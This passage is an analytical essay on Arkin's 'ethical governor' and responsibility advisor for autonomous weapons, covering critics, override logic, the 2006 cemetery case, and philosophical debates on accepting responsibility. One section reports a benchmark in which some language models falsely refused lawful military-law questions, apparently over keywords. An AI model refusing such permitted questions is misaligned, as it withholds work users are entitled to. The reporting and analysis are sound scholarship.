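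The soldier, however, understands the order, could choose to obey it, and may face trial for choosing wrongly. The threshold for refusal also differs. Under the doctrine Arkin and colleagues cite, following orders is a defence unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. This lets soldiers obey an order of doubtful legality. The governor instead blocks the attack whenever the evidence fits a prohibition, even when the result is odd. It would therefore refuse some attacks that a conscientious soldier would carry out, and some of those refusals would be mistakes.

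Arkin and colleagues also discuss two conditions that courts at Nuremberg set for soldiers who pleaded that they had followed orders. The soldier had to believe that the act was permissible and the only morally reasonable one available. Arkin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to show that a robot meets these conditions, because inspectors can read its stored rules. But nobody can put a robot on trial, so it does not need a defence, and they conclude that responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it.

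The governor has least in common with a conscientious objector, who refuses something the law permits or even commands because of personal convictions, often at some personal sacrifice. Neither refuses in order to survive (Arkin's robots need no drive for self-preservation), but they share little else. The governor enforces the rules of the same institution that orders the attack, as Arkin intends. He writes that a battlefield robot should not "derive its own beliefs" about the morality of killing but should apply those that humanity has already settled on, a passage that Fleischman (2015) quotes in order to attack it in *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*.

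This seems wise, because a weapon that invented its own ethics would be alarming. But it has a drawback, which Matthias described in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. People in Nazi Germany saved lives by refusing orders, and during the Arab Spring some soldiers refused to shoot at their fellow citizens. If a government writes rules that allow such orders, the weapon's governor will allow them too.

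Calling the governor's action a refusal doesn't require a theory of machine moral agency, because the word here means only that a rule has blocked something the machine could otherwise have done. A cash machine refuses a withdrawal above the daily limit in the same sense, without making a moral judgment. Arkin claims no more than this for his robots. In a chapter for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), he writes that military robots are unlikely to be moral agents any time soon, and that to a roboticist autonomy means handing decisions to a machine that humans have programmed.

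How seriously to take a refusal depends on how good the rule is and how reliable the evidence is. The weapon is in effect carrying out an instruction from whoever wrote the rule. That person may have thought about hospitals for months, in calm conditions and with legal advice, but has never seen the building in question.

### Whether rules can capture the laws of war

Arkin gives good reasons to doubt that programmers can turn the laws of war into rules for a machine. In the UN chapter he notes that ethical codes are abstract and conflict with one another, that their conditions are imprecise and change meaning with context, and that the actions they require are often vague. For example, he describes one constraint as protecting cultural property, but its logical form blocks an attack on any identified target near a landmark. That would include a tank parked down the road from a museum, which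 might be a lawful target for a small missile. Someone also has to decide how many metres count as near. Proportionality is harder to program, because the law requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, and the prototype replaces this judgement with a table of invented values.

Some critics think better programming would not help. Fleischman quotes Peter Asaro, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who calls the rules of war "a hodge-podge of laws, rules, heuristics, and principles". He thinks they mainly serve to make people think about what they are doing and do not dictate a particular action in each situation. Fleischman also cites Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who argue that a formal system for all moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant rule and every relevant aspect of the situation.

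Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, use mathematics to make a related argument. They construct a case in which a robot has two options, one clearly better, but can find out which only by solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. No algorithm can do this for every program. They admit that the case is artificial.

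These arguments make it implausible that a program could answer every moral question correctly. But the governor does not have to do that if it can hold fire whenever it lacks an answer. Arkin and colleagues write that, if designers leave out the override to fire, the system "can only err on the side of not firing", but their formula does not support this. It requires positive evidence that the target is a combatant, so poor evidence on that point prevents a shot. But it also requires positive evidence of something like a nearby hospital before a prohibition applies. If the hospital is missing from the map and the sensors fail to recognise it, the prohibition does not apply, and the governor may permit the attack without any human override.

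Matthias complains in the interview that the rules also contradict each other. Arkin's book reproduces rules of engagement for Kosovo that protect civilian objects but also make any enemy aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target. As Matthias reads them, this would include an airliner under the control of the enemy's civil aviation authority. The formula handles this contradiction better than he allows, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation, but the airliner is still in danger if the sensors misidentify it as a bomber.

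### What the sensors report

Arkin and his co-authors concede that their work assumes that a weapon can identify targets accurately, which in 2012 they called "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to surpass humans at this eventually, because machines can draw on more sensors and process their data faster.

Both sides of this argument have cited the American cruiser Vincennes's downing of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, cites the theory that the crew fitted new information to what they already expected, which he says robots need not do. Fleischman points out that the software was also at fault. When the ships combined their radar data, the system gave the airliner a label that had recently belonged to a friendly fighter coming in to land, so the airliner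 could appear to be descending to attack. In his earlier *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, he notes that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian signal.

A governor would not have feared an attack as the crew did, and might have given the civilian signal its proper weight. But if it accepted the label as fact, it could have reached the same result without any error in reasoning. When an operator can override a governor, both may depend on the same faulty data, so their agreement is sometimes weaker evidence than it appears.

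Arkin's main reply is that autonomous weapons should be compared with human soldiers. He does not believe that such a weapon can be perfectly ethical, but he is convinced that it can behave more ethically than they do. It does not have to shoot first to protect itself, and it has no desire for revenge. As evidence, he cites a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

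These figures are disturbing, but Arkin has no equivalent figures for machines, and says it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed. The survey is mostly about attitudes and fairly minor abuse, while the governor's job is to prevent unlawful killing. To know whether it would do that better than soldiers, we would need to compare how often each attacks the wrong people in similar situations. If the governor did better, its remaining errors would not be a decisive objection to it, but they would still matter to an operator deciding whether to trust a particular refusal.

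### The smoke-screen charge

Fleischman's most serious objection is that the governor helps win acceptance for weapons that should not exist. He calls it an "ethical smoke-screen" that legitimises research on autonomous weapons, and thinks scientists should refuse to take part.

1. Nobody can build a governor that reliably applies the laws of war in the confusion of battle.
2. The promise of one nevertheless makes autonomous weapons look acceptable.
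3. Research on the governor therefore helps to bring about weapons without the restraint that was supposed to justify them.

In the earlier paper, Fleischman suggests that the research may also be a "salve to the consciences" of those who do it. He presents this speculation about motives only as a possibility, and his argument does not need it, since a sincere researcher can provide cover for a bad project. His argument depends on the second premise, but he offers little evidence for it. He does not show that any government approved an autonomous weapon because it expected a governor to restrain it.

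Fleischman also argues that, even if the governor worked, weapons that spare soldiers and appear to fight cleanly make it easier to start wars, so they may save some lives in each war while causing more wars. This could be true, but it would count equally against body armour and precise missiles, and it gives no particular reason to object to a component that can only prevent attacks. The argument is strongest against the claim that the governor makes autonomous weapons humane overall.

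### Whether this is moral control

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, questions the comparison between an ethical governor and the governor on a steam engine. The person who runs an engine wants it to stay within safe limits, but an army that installs an ethical governor also wants to win, which the governor sometimes makes harder. He argues that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in Arkin's proposed design. In the interview he adds that the military writes the rules of engagement and keeps the program secret, so the enemy, who has the most to lose, cannot check either.

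Matthias's claim that this is impossible seems too strong. A haulage company may resent the device that limits its lorries' speed, but the device still works if inspectors check it. Arkin also observes that atrocities damage public support and troop morale, so an army has its own reasons to prevent them. Matthias is more convincing when he says that independent third parties should design the moral component and that the public should be able to examine it. If an army could secretly edit its own prohibitions, outsiders could not tell whether its governor would ever refuse anything important.

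He has two further objections. The first is that the governor treats morality as correcting deviations from a reference action by negative feedback, as Watt's device corrects an engine's speed, and so leaves out conscience and dissent. This criticism applies more to the name than to the mechanism, since a prohibition simply blocks an attack, but he is right that the governor cannot dissent from its own rules. The second is that Arkin confuses laws, rules of just war, terms of engagement and moral rules. The formula supports this objection, because it treats a prohibition about mission boundaries exactly like one about hospitals.

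More accurately, the governor controls compliance with law and orders. That may be enough to make it useful, since most atrocities break the law. But an operator who overrides a refusal is going against someone's encoding of a legal rule or an order, which is not necessarily immoral.

### Refusals in practice

No weapon in service is publicly known to refuse attacks on ethical grounds in the way Arkin proposes. In 2017 he described the field as basic research and judged that battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away". In one of the closest projects he mentioned, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested constraints that kept an unmanned undersea vehicle out of forbidden areas during a search.

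Armies are now interested in large language models, which can refuse requests because of their training. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how 21 such models handle military rules. They took clauses from the US Law of War manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and had three families of models turn them into multiple-choice questions. After removing duplicates and checking the questions by hand, they had 519 in 12 categories. One asks when an attack likely to kill 15 civilians may go ahead. The correct answer is only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions.

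The models' average accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. Only six of the 21 models ever refused, for a total of 33 refusals in nearly 11,000 answers. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, on nine questions (1.7 per cent), followed by DeepSeek R1 with seven. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused questions about weapons control status (the orders that set how freely a unit may fire), apparently because of words such as "engage". Qwen refused questions about the law of neutrality, perhaps because they touched on politics.

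Johns and colleagues say that refusals tend to cluster in high-stakes areas such as engagement criteria and the treatment of detainees, but 33 cases are too few to be sure of a pattern. They also report that DeepSeek's refusals fell in nine categories, which is impossible with seven refusals. The overall refusal rate may be low partly because they screened the questions for violence, so that models would not refuse because of keywords.

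Because every question had a lawful answer, the researchers counted every refusal as a false refusal. They also counted any reply that did not match one of the options, so some "refusals" may be formatting errors. Either way, the model did not judge an attack unlawful and decline to take part, so its behaviour is closer to a malfunction than to a soldier's refusal. The benchmark also does not measure the refusals that matter most, which are refusals of unlawful orders. A model that picks the right answer about proportionality might still help to plan a disproportionate strike when an officer asks for one.

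The researchers suggest using the questions to train small models that would check the output of larger planning systems and flag breaches of military rules. Arkin and colleagues deliberately avoided this kind of ethical governor in 2009, keeping opaque machine learning out of the ethical components so that people could inspect the rules. When their governor blocks an attack, it can show the operator which constraint the attack would violate and the law behind it. A trained model could also produce an explanation, but the operator could not easily tell whether it was the real reason for the refusal.

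## The override that requires an operator to accept responsibility

When the ethical governor blocks an attack, it can report which rule the attack would break. In Arkin's design, a component called the responsibility advisor shows the operator this reason and requires them to accept responsibility before the weapon can fire. Arkin and colleagues presented the advisor in 2009 partly as a reply to Sparrow. They agreed that it must be clear who is responsible for an autonomous weapon, but thought this was possible if people explicitly accepted responsibility at each stage of the weapon's deployment. They added that it would be naive to expect the advisor to settle every question of responsibility.

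A person may override the robot and make it act unethically, or the robot may act unethically without anyone intending it, because a rule was incomplete or someone applied it badly. The advisor therefore requires someone to accept responsibility before the mission as well as at the moment of an override.

### Accepting the mission

In the prototype, the operator logs in with their name, military identity number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks these details. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. The advisor then presents the mission's obligations (the rules about which targets the weapon must attack) one at a time in plain language. The operator confirms each one with a click and sees related cases from the news, with the applicable laws and a rating of how relevant each case is. Next, the advisor presents only the prohibitions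 that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission.

The full design goes further than the prototype by requiring explanations of why the attacks are militarily necessary, how the system decides who is a combatant and how it keeps its response proportionate. Operators can also read what expert ethicists thought of similar missions. The people who write the rules of engagement, and those who translate the rules into a form the machine can use, accept responsibility for their own part.

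When the operator types their name, nobody knows which targets the weapon will find. The operator can accept the rules and the decision to send out a weapon that follows them, as Matthias's user accepts a machine after reading its manual. That acceptance is only as informed as the operator's reading of the rules. Arkin and colleagues want operators to understand the justification for every obligation, but the prototype records only that they clicked, which is weak evidence that they understood.

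### Overriding a refusal

The override procedure asks for more, and it concerns a particular attack that the governor has already blocked.

1. The advisor shows the operator each constraint that the attack would violate, with the reasoning behind the perceived violation and any relevant expert opinion. The operator can ask for more detail, down to the text of the law.
2. The operator acknowledges understanding each violation and checks it off.
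3. A second authorised person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, supplies a separate coded authorisation.
4. The weapon becomes able to fire.
5. The system logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities and legal counsel, both in the US military and among unnamed "International Authorities".
6. When the operator tries to fire, the system warns again of any constraint the attack violates, and of the absence of any obligation to attack. The operator must then pull the trigger a second time, which confirms their responsibility once more.

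Arkin told the magazine Communications of the ACM that he hoped the message to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. It might, if operators believe that somebody will read it and act on it. But the same message goes out when an operator corrects an obvious mistake by the governor, so it could discourage such corrections too.

The two-key rule is a modified version of a Pentagon safety precept for unmanned systems. It requires at least two independent, valid messages in the proper sequence from two different "authorized command entities". None of the messages may come from the platform that launches the weapon, so the robot cannot supply one itself.

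The wording still leaves some room for machines. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) defined an authorised entity as an operator or a "control element", and explained that control might pass entirely to the unmanned system. Its successor, the department's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), more clearly distinguishes a "command entity", which is a human in a position of authority, from a "control entity", which may be a human or software. Elsewhere in their paper, Arkin and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by asking for two separate individuals, and anyone who built the system would need to follow that version.

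### The permission table

The operator's override reverses the value that the governor has given to Permission-To-Fire. Arkin and colleagues set out the four possibilities.

| Governor's setting | Operator overrides? | Final value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | The refusal stands |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | The operator overrides the refusal |
| Permission to fire | No | Can fire | The weapon carries out its obligation to fire |
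| Permission to fire | Yes | Cannot fire | The operator stops the attack |

The final value is the exclusive OR of the two inputs, which is true when exactly one of them is true. If *G* is the governor's setting and *V* is the override, then

$$\text{Final} = G \oplus V$$

This works at the moment the operator gives the command, but the governor recomputes its evidence and rechecks its constraints in every cycle, as Arkin and colleagues explained in 2012. If the override stays on while the governor's setting changes, the results are odd.

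Suppose an operator overrides a refusal to attack a truck parked beside a museum, and the truck then drives away into open country. The governor now permits the attack. Its permission and the operator's override are both true, which makes the final value false, so the override blocks the attack it was meant to allow.

The reverse case is much worse. The governor has permitted an attack on the truck, and the operator presses stop because a bus is approaching. A second later the sensors also detect the bus, and the governor withdraws its permission because the attack would now harm too many civilians. *G* is now false and *V* is still true, so the weapon can fire even though the operator and the governor have both ruled out the attack. Nobody supplied a second key or read a list of violations, because the operator only pressed stop.

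Arkin and colleagues probably did not intend this. Their text has the operator setting the variable to false, which would hold whatever the governor did next, whereas their table has the operator reversing it. Separate commands would remove the problem. If *K* is the two-key command to fire and *S* is the command to stop, the rule could be

$$\text{Final} = (G \lor K) \land \lnot S$$

A stop command then always prevents firing. The command to fire should also expire when the attack it was meant for ends, or it would permit attacks on later targets.

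The paper also describes a narrower mechanism, in which the operator removes one or more constraints and leaves the others in place. This seems safer because reversing the final value bypasses every check, including those the governor has not reached. When a prohibition blocks an attack, the governor stops before it searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians, so an operator who reverses the result may release a bomb without that search. If the operator removes only the prohibition, the governor can continue to the remaining checks.

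The two mechanisms do not combine well, though. Once the operator has removed the only constraint that forbids the attack, the governor permits it, and an override that is still on would then block it. Removing a constraint can also lift more protection than the operator intended. If the system marks the constraint as inactive for the mission, an operator who meant to attack one truck has lifted the protection of every museum in the area.

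### Why firing needs two people

A single operator can stop the weapon immediately from the console, which Arkin and colleagues compare to an emergency stop. The advisor still shows the operator which obligations they are neglecting, but they do not have to read an explanation before the weapon stops.

It makes sense to require a second key for firing but not for stopping, because an army can often carry out a wrongly cancelled attack later, but nobody can undo a wrongful killing. If stopping also required a second key, people might die while the operator looked for a colleague. A second key for firing gives another person the chance to notice that the operator is angry, confused or reading the wrong map.

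This reasoning is weaker for a ship's missile defence, where a mistaken stop can lead to deaths. Arkin's team was thinking of a drone that hunts for targets, and it seems right to make such a drone easy to stop.

They do not recommend the override to fire, even if it requires two keys. They write that it may be wise to leave it out so that operators have no opportunity to violate the laws of war. Without it, the governor could still permit an unlawful attack by mistake, but nobody could order the weapon to make an attack that the governor had correctly identified as unlawful.

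Without the override, the governor's false refusals stand, though the army can still attack by other means. If a drone wrongly refuses to strike an ammunition store, a commander can send a piloted aircraft, with whatever approval that normally requires. This takes longer, and soldiers under fire from the building could die during the delay. Whether to include the override therefore depends heavily on how often the governor is wrong in urgent cases, which nobody has measured.

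### The robot as an extension of the soldier

Arkin and colleagues argue that an override turns an autonomous robot into an extension of a soldier, and so the operators must accept all responsibility for their actions. They define an autonomous robot as one that needs no direct human involvement beyond general instructions about its mission. A robot that acts as an extension of a soldier is under a human's direct authority, especially in its use of lethal force.

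This is partly right, since an operator who overrides the system has decided on the particular attack. In a survey for the same project, people also placed more responsibility on the soldier when the soldier was in control. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the US Army, says that respondents held the soldier more responsible than anyone else for the lethal errors of a robot used as an extension of the soldier, and blamed the robot's designer 31 per cent less for these errors than for those of an autonomous robot. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the public may hold different views. The survey also did not ask about a robot that had first refused to attack.

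The claim holds only if the override releases one attack on one target. If the robot keeps choosing targets after the operator reverses the permission, it is still an autonomous weapon, and the operator has only switched off its safeguards. The table does not make clear which happens, since its second row shows only that the system "can fire".

Even for a single attack, "all responsibility" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, because Arkin and colleagues also want the people who write and translate the rules to accept responsibility. If the advisor shows the operator a badly translated rule, and the operator overrides it because it makes no sense, the translator has contributed to whatever follows.

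### Walzer's "imminent catastrophe"

Arkin and colleagues draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer to explain why anyone should be able to override the laws of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer distinguishes four positions: an army may ignore the laws of war whenever breaking them seems more useful, let them erode as its cause comes to seem more urgent, obey them whatever the consequences, or obey them except in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues want the robot always to obey the laws, and they would leave the exception for catastrophe to human beings.

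Walzer's exception is narrow. His best-known example is Britain's bombing of German cities when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany. According to *Ethics Foundations*, an introduction on a British military ethics website, this justification weakens as alternatives appear, such as new allies or more accurate weapons. It is weak in most current wars, which states fight for political interests or regional influence rather than for survival. Even in a real emergency, Walzer thinks the victims keep their rights, and a soldier or statesman who overrides those rights must accept the guilt.

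This last point probably appealed to Arkin's team because it fits a system that asks people to accept responsibility for breaking a rule, but it is a poor argument for putting the override on an operator's console. Someone who wants to bomb a convoy outside a hospital can rarely know whether their country's survival depends on it, and neither can their immediate superior. Arkin's team also asks for multiple confirmations in the chain of command, but such a decision belongs to a government. If Walzer's emergency were the only reason for the override, hardly any unit would ever need it.

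### Breaking a sound refusal and correcting a false one

A far more common reason for an override would be that the governor had made a mistake. A refusal is sound if the attack really would break a rule that binds the operator, and overriding it means breaking the law or disobeying orders. A refusal is false if the attack is lawful and justified, and overriding it corrects an error.

Arkin and colleagues use the same procedure whether the system's refusal is sound or mistaken, so the operator's signature can mean very different things. When the refusal is sound, checking off the violated constraint is close to confessing in advance, because the operator acknowledges that the building is a hospital and that the law protects it, and attacks anyway. In Duff's terms, they have little left to offer except a justification, such as Walzer's.

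An operator who thinks the refusal is mistaken does not believe that there is a violation. In the example of the school, they think the building is now an ammunition store, but they have to acknowledge a violation to override the refusal. If they are right, the log contains an admission of something that never happened. If they are wrong, an investigator may read the log as proof that they knowingly attacked a school, when they had made a mistake. The difference matters to the operator, because whether an attack was a war crime can depend on what they knew, and to the victims' families, who would want to know which it was.

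The procedure could easily separate these cases by using two forms. On one, the operator would have to state that the governor's facts are wrong and give their evidence. On the other, the operator would have to state that the governor's facts are right and that they intend to break the rule. The person with the second key would then know whether they were confirming an error by the governor, in which case they should check the evidence about the school themselves, or agreeing to a violation.

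A third case needs neither form. If a tank stands just outside the permitted zone, a superior with the right authority may be able to extend the zone. Since each constraint is stored with its origin, the advisor could show the operator when to ask for permission instead of overriding.

When the governor wrongly refuses an attack, correcting its information would often be better than overriding the refusal. If the operator could change the map entry from a school to an ammunition store, the governor would recompute its evidence and still check for a clinic next door. But a dishonest operator could also use such changes to break the law less conspicuously, since relabelling a school looks less alarming in a log than attacking one. A change that removes a protection should therefore require the same two keys and notice to lawyers as an override.

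The design includes another kind of refusal, which gives the operator no information about the target. Arkin and colleagues gave the robot a numerical score that they call guilt, though they make clear that the robot does not feel any. The score rises when people criticise the robot's conduct or when a strike does more damage than the robot estimated. In one simulation, a strike estimated to harm no civilians killed two and badly damaged a building, which added 57.75 points towards a limit of 100. The researchers chose the numbers arbitrarily. When the score reaches the limit, all the robot's weapons shut down until people have reviewed its conduct.

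Operators may be able to override this shutdown if they explicitly take responsibility and submit to an external review. An operator could be right that the next target is lawful and still have a strong reason not to fire, because the robot has been underestimating the harm it does. By signing for the override, the operator would admit to knowing about these underestimates.

### The cemetery

In July 2006, an American Predator drone photographed Taliban fighters standing in rows in southern Afghanistan. There were about 190 of them, according to NBC News' *U.S. passes up chance to strike Taliban*. The army wanted to attack, but the men were in a cemetery, probably at a funeral for fighters killed earlier that day. The military decided not to strike them "at that specific location and time", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*. An army intelligence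 officer complained to NBC that the men had "lived to fight another day".

Arkin's laboratory used this event to test both the governor and the advisor. In the governor's simulation, the drone finds the group, the governor blocks it from firing because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and the scenario ends. An operator might want to override that decision.

The operator has logged in, chosen the mission and accepted an obligation to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside the permitted zone. The advisor has also shown them a prohibition on attacking targets near cultural property, and they have typed their name. When the drone finds the funeral, both the obligation and the prohibition apply, and the prohibition takes precedence. The final value is false, as in the first row of the table.

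The advisor now shows the operator the prohibition, its text and the reason it applies. The operator checks off the prohibition, and their superior enters the second code. The final value becomes true, as in the second row, and the system notifies the lawyers and higher authorities. The operator pulls the trigger, reads the warning and pulls the trigger again.

The governor stopped at the prohibition, so it has not yet weighed the attack against the harm to any civilians among the mourners. That check might well have ruled out the attack, because the military need to attack such groups was relatively low in the simulation. The governor would have made this check if the operator had removed only the cemetery rule.

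Suppose the operator hesitates before pulling the trigger, and meanwhile the funeral ends and the fighters walk out onto an empty road inside the zone. The prohibition no longer applies, so the governor permits the attack. But if the override is still on, the weapon cannot fire (fourth row of the table), and the operator would have to cancel the override to attack.

It is also unclear what the operator would have admitted by signing. The governor made no factual mistake about the cemetery. But the laboratory based its constraint on the laws of war, whereas the officers in 2006 said the rules of engagement had stopped them. NBC reported that the military could waive those rules for a valuable enough target, as it had in June when it killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaida in Iraq, in a strike that also killed three women. It is debatable whether the law protected fighters who had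 gathered in a cemetery. The operator might therefore have confessed to breaking the laws of war when they had only lacked a waiver.

A real waiver would also have needed approval from people more senior than the design requires. NBC reported that commanders at the regional air operations centre had to approve every airstrike, and that a sensitive target could go up to the general in command. An operator and their immediate superior might therefore have held two keys without the authority to use them.

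The notice to international authorities seems the least realistic step. When the photograph of the funeral leaked, Defense Department officials first tried to stop its further publication, according to CBS News. A department that reacted this way to a picture of a funeral it had decided not to attack is unlikely to agree to automatic reports of attacks that may have been illegal.

### What the laboratory tested

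Arkin and colleagues tested only the part of the advisor that works before a mission. One of the experimenters played a naive user and prepared missions based on two real events. For the cemetery, the advisor correctly showed an obligation to fire on the fighters and a prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other event was recorded on video. An American Apache helicopter fired on three men who were planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. For this mission, the advisor correctly presented the rules about prisoners and the wounded.

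This showed that the software could find and display the relevant rules, but not how a real operator would respond, since the person at the keyboard already knew what the system was for and had helped to build or study it. The researchers did not measure whether anyone understood the rules better, made different decisions or thought harder before signing. They also did not test the override, which was still a design. Operators may well refuse to sign in the cemetery case, but they may also check the boxes without reading them.

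Arkin and colleagues wrote that further experiments would compare how well advised and unadvised users followed the law. In his final report to the army in September 2009, Arkin gave no results from such a comparison and wrote only that his team had "prototyped and demonstrated" the advisor. He told *Communications of the ACM* that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the architecture, and that researchers usually hear little or nothing back after handing in such a project. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, published after the project, Arkin still listed making the assignment of responsibility "clear and explicit for all concerned parties" among the daunting problems that remained.

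## Whether accepting responsibility makes a person responsible

In Arkin's design, an operator who overrides a refusal to fire must acknowledge every violation on the screen, obtain a second person's code and pull the trigger twice. Arkin and colleagues wanted these steps to make the operator responsible for the attack. Philosophers have recently become interested in whether any declaration can make someone responsible. Boll (2024), in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, lists some of the puzzles, such as why we take responsibility for accidents that were not our fault and whether anyone can take responsibility for another person's actions or for what an AI system does. Boll adds that taking responsibility is complicated even for people who have plainly done wrong.

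A signature could have several effects. It could record a responsibility that someone already has. A nurse who initials a chart after giving an injection was already responsible for it, and the initials only help others find out who gave it. A signature could also create accountability, as when a villager volunteers to keep the key to the hall and then has to explain why the door was open all night. Finally, it could transfer liability, or at least extend it. Parents who guarantee their daughter's mortgage owe the bank money if she stops paying, although they never missed a payment themselves.

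Finally, it is hard to find an ordinary example of a signature making someone blameworthy. Suppose the parents also signed a statement that any lie in their daughter's application was their fault. Unless they had something to do with the lie, the statement would be false.

### The general and the operator

A general signs a statement accepting responsibility for whatever a new autonomous weapon does over the coming year. The weapon searches for enemy vehicles, unsupervised in flight. Engineers have tested it thoroughly, and the general has read their reports and chosen an area with few civilians. Four months later it destroys a bus full of farm workers, and nobody can work out why. In this hypothetical case, using the weapon was a reasonable decision on the evidence available, although some critics of these weapons would say that it never could be.

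In the other case, a drone refuses to attack a building. The operator reads on the screen that the building is a school where lessons began an hour ago, and can see children in the yard. The operator has no reason to doubt any of this, but accepts responsibility, obtains the second key and fires.

The general controlled whether the weapon flew, but did not control or foresee the attack on the bus. The operator controlled the attack on the school and knew about it. Most accounts of blame require control and knowledge, and the operator had both before signing anything.

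### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, describe something like the general's signature. They agree with Sparrow that it would be wrong to fight a war in which nobody is responsible for what the weapons do, but they think a person of high standing could prevent this by signing what they call a "blank check". They do not endorse autonomous weapons.

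1. Somebody must be responsible for every act in a war.
2. When a truly autonomous robot commits an atrocity, it is pointless to punish the robot, which cannot suffer, and unfair to blame its programmers or an officer who never agreed to take the blame.
3. People can connect two things just by agreeing to connect them, even where no cause links them.
4. A person of high rank who understands the danger, and whom nobody has forced, can therefore agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the robots do.
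5. It is fair to hold people to such an agreement.
6. If someone has signed, there is therefore somebody whom we can justly hold responsible.

The third premise is the unusual one. Champagne and Tonkens compare it to language, where the word "chair" refers to chairs only because English speakers treat it that way. They admit that blaming someone on this basis resembles scapegoating, but think informed consent removes the injustice. They also describe accepting responsibility as an exchange, in which a president or general gives up some freedom for the prestige of the office. The captain of a ship already accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job, even when nobody can trace that conduct to her.

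These comparisons do not give the argument enough support. Agreement can settle what a word refers to because nothing else does. It can also create a debt, which is why the parents' guarantee works. But agreement cannot settle whether the general did anything wrong in the bus case, which depends on what the general knew and did. Similarly, a navy can appoint the captain on the condition that she loses her command if the ship runs aground while she is asleep. Losing it would not show that she was careless if she had trained her officers well and left sensible orders.

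Champagne and Tonkens also appeal to medical consent. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts its risks and gives up some grounds for complaint. But if the operation goes badly despite everyone's care, nobody thinks the patient is to blame. The cases also differ in who bears the risk, since the patient accepts a risk to their own body, whereas the general accepts a risk to farm workers who never agreed to it.

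The proposal concerns robots that choose their own ends, which Champagne and Tonkens say no existing military robot does. It was not meant to cover an operator at a console. Champagne and Tonkens set aside Arkin's responsibility advisor because Arkin restores ordinary human responsibility by restricting what the robot may do.

### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a more demanding kind of acceptance in 2022. They object that a blank check assigns responsibility only nominally, because the responsibility attaches to an office. They want the individual to accept praise or blame as a judgement on their own character, and they want that judgement to be justified and fair. Such a judgement normally requires that the person intended the effect, caused it, understood what might follow and could have chosen otherwise. Taddeo and Blanchard think that unpredictable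 weapons make the first three conditions hard to meet.

Taddeo and Blanchard propose a "moral gambit", in which the people who design, develop and deploy an autonomous weapon accept responsibility for what they intend it to do, and also for effects that nobody foresaw, in the hope that nothing will go wrong. They must accept freely and with full information, so the army has to buy systems whose workings people can interpret, assess how predictable those systems are, train the people who decide and audit the results. Nobody may impose the gambit on them or make it part of their job. Champagne and Tonkens, by contrast, would make acceptance a condition of high office.

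Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons whose purpose is not to kill or permanently injure, such as a system that disables equipment. With a lethal weapon, the person who signs is gambling with other people's lives. Civilians have a right not to be attacked. Enemy soldiers may have given up that right, but only on the understanding that their opponents will kill them deliberately and within the rules, not through a machine's unintended behaviour. So on this view the general should not have signed, and no army should have allowed it.

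This restriction is sensible, but the gambit has a problem even for weapons that only damage objects. Taddeo and Blanchard say that holding people responsible for unpredictable effects would be unjustified, because they did not intend those effects, and unfair, because they could not have foreseen them. Volunteering may deal with the unfairness, just as it is fair for someone who enters a lottery to lose the price of the ticket. But the volunteer still did not intend the effects and could not have foreseen them. If judging the person's character was unjustified before they volunteered, it is hard to see why it would be justified afterwards.

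### The redundancy dilemma

In 2022, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener turned this kind of worry into an objection to the blank check. The objection applies to operators as well as generals.

1. A person deserves blame for a killing only if they were at fault in bringing it about.
2. Declaring that one accepts responsibility does not change whether one was at fault.
3. Anyone who signs either was at fault for some other reason or was not.
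4. If they were, they would have deserved blame without signing.
5. If they were not, they do not deserve blame even after signing.

Acceptance is therefore redundant where the person is already blameworthy and insufficient where the person is not.

We can check this by removing the signature from each case. Suppose a software error lets the operator fire the drone after reading the warning, without signing a declaration. The operator still knew that there were children in the yard and chose to fire, so they are no less to blame. Now suppose the general's statement was lost in the post and the weapon flew anyway. The general made the same decision on the same evidence, so it would be odd if losing the statement made the general less guilty.

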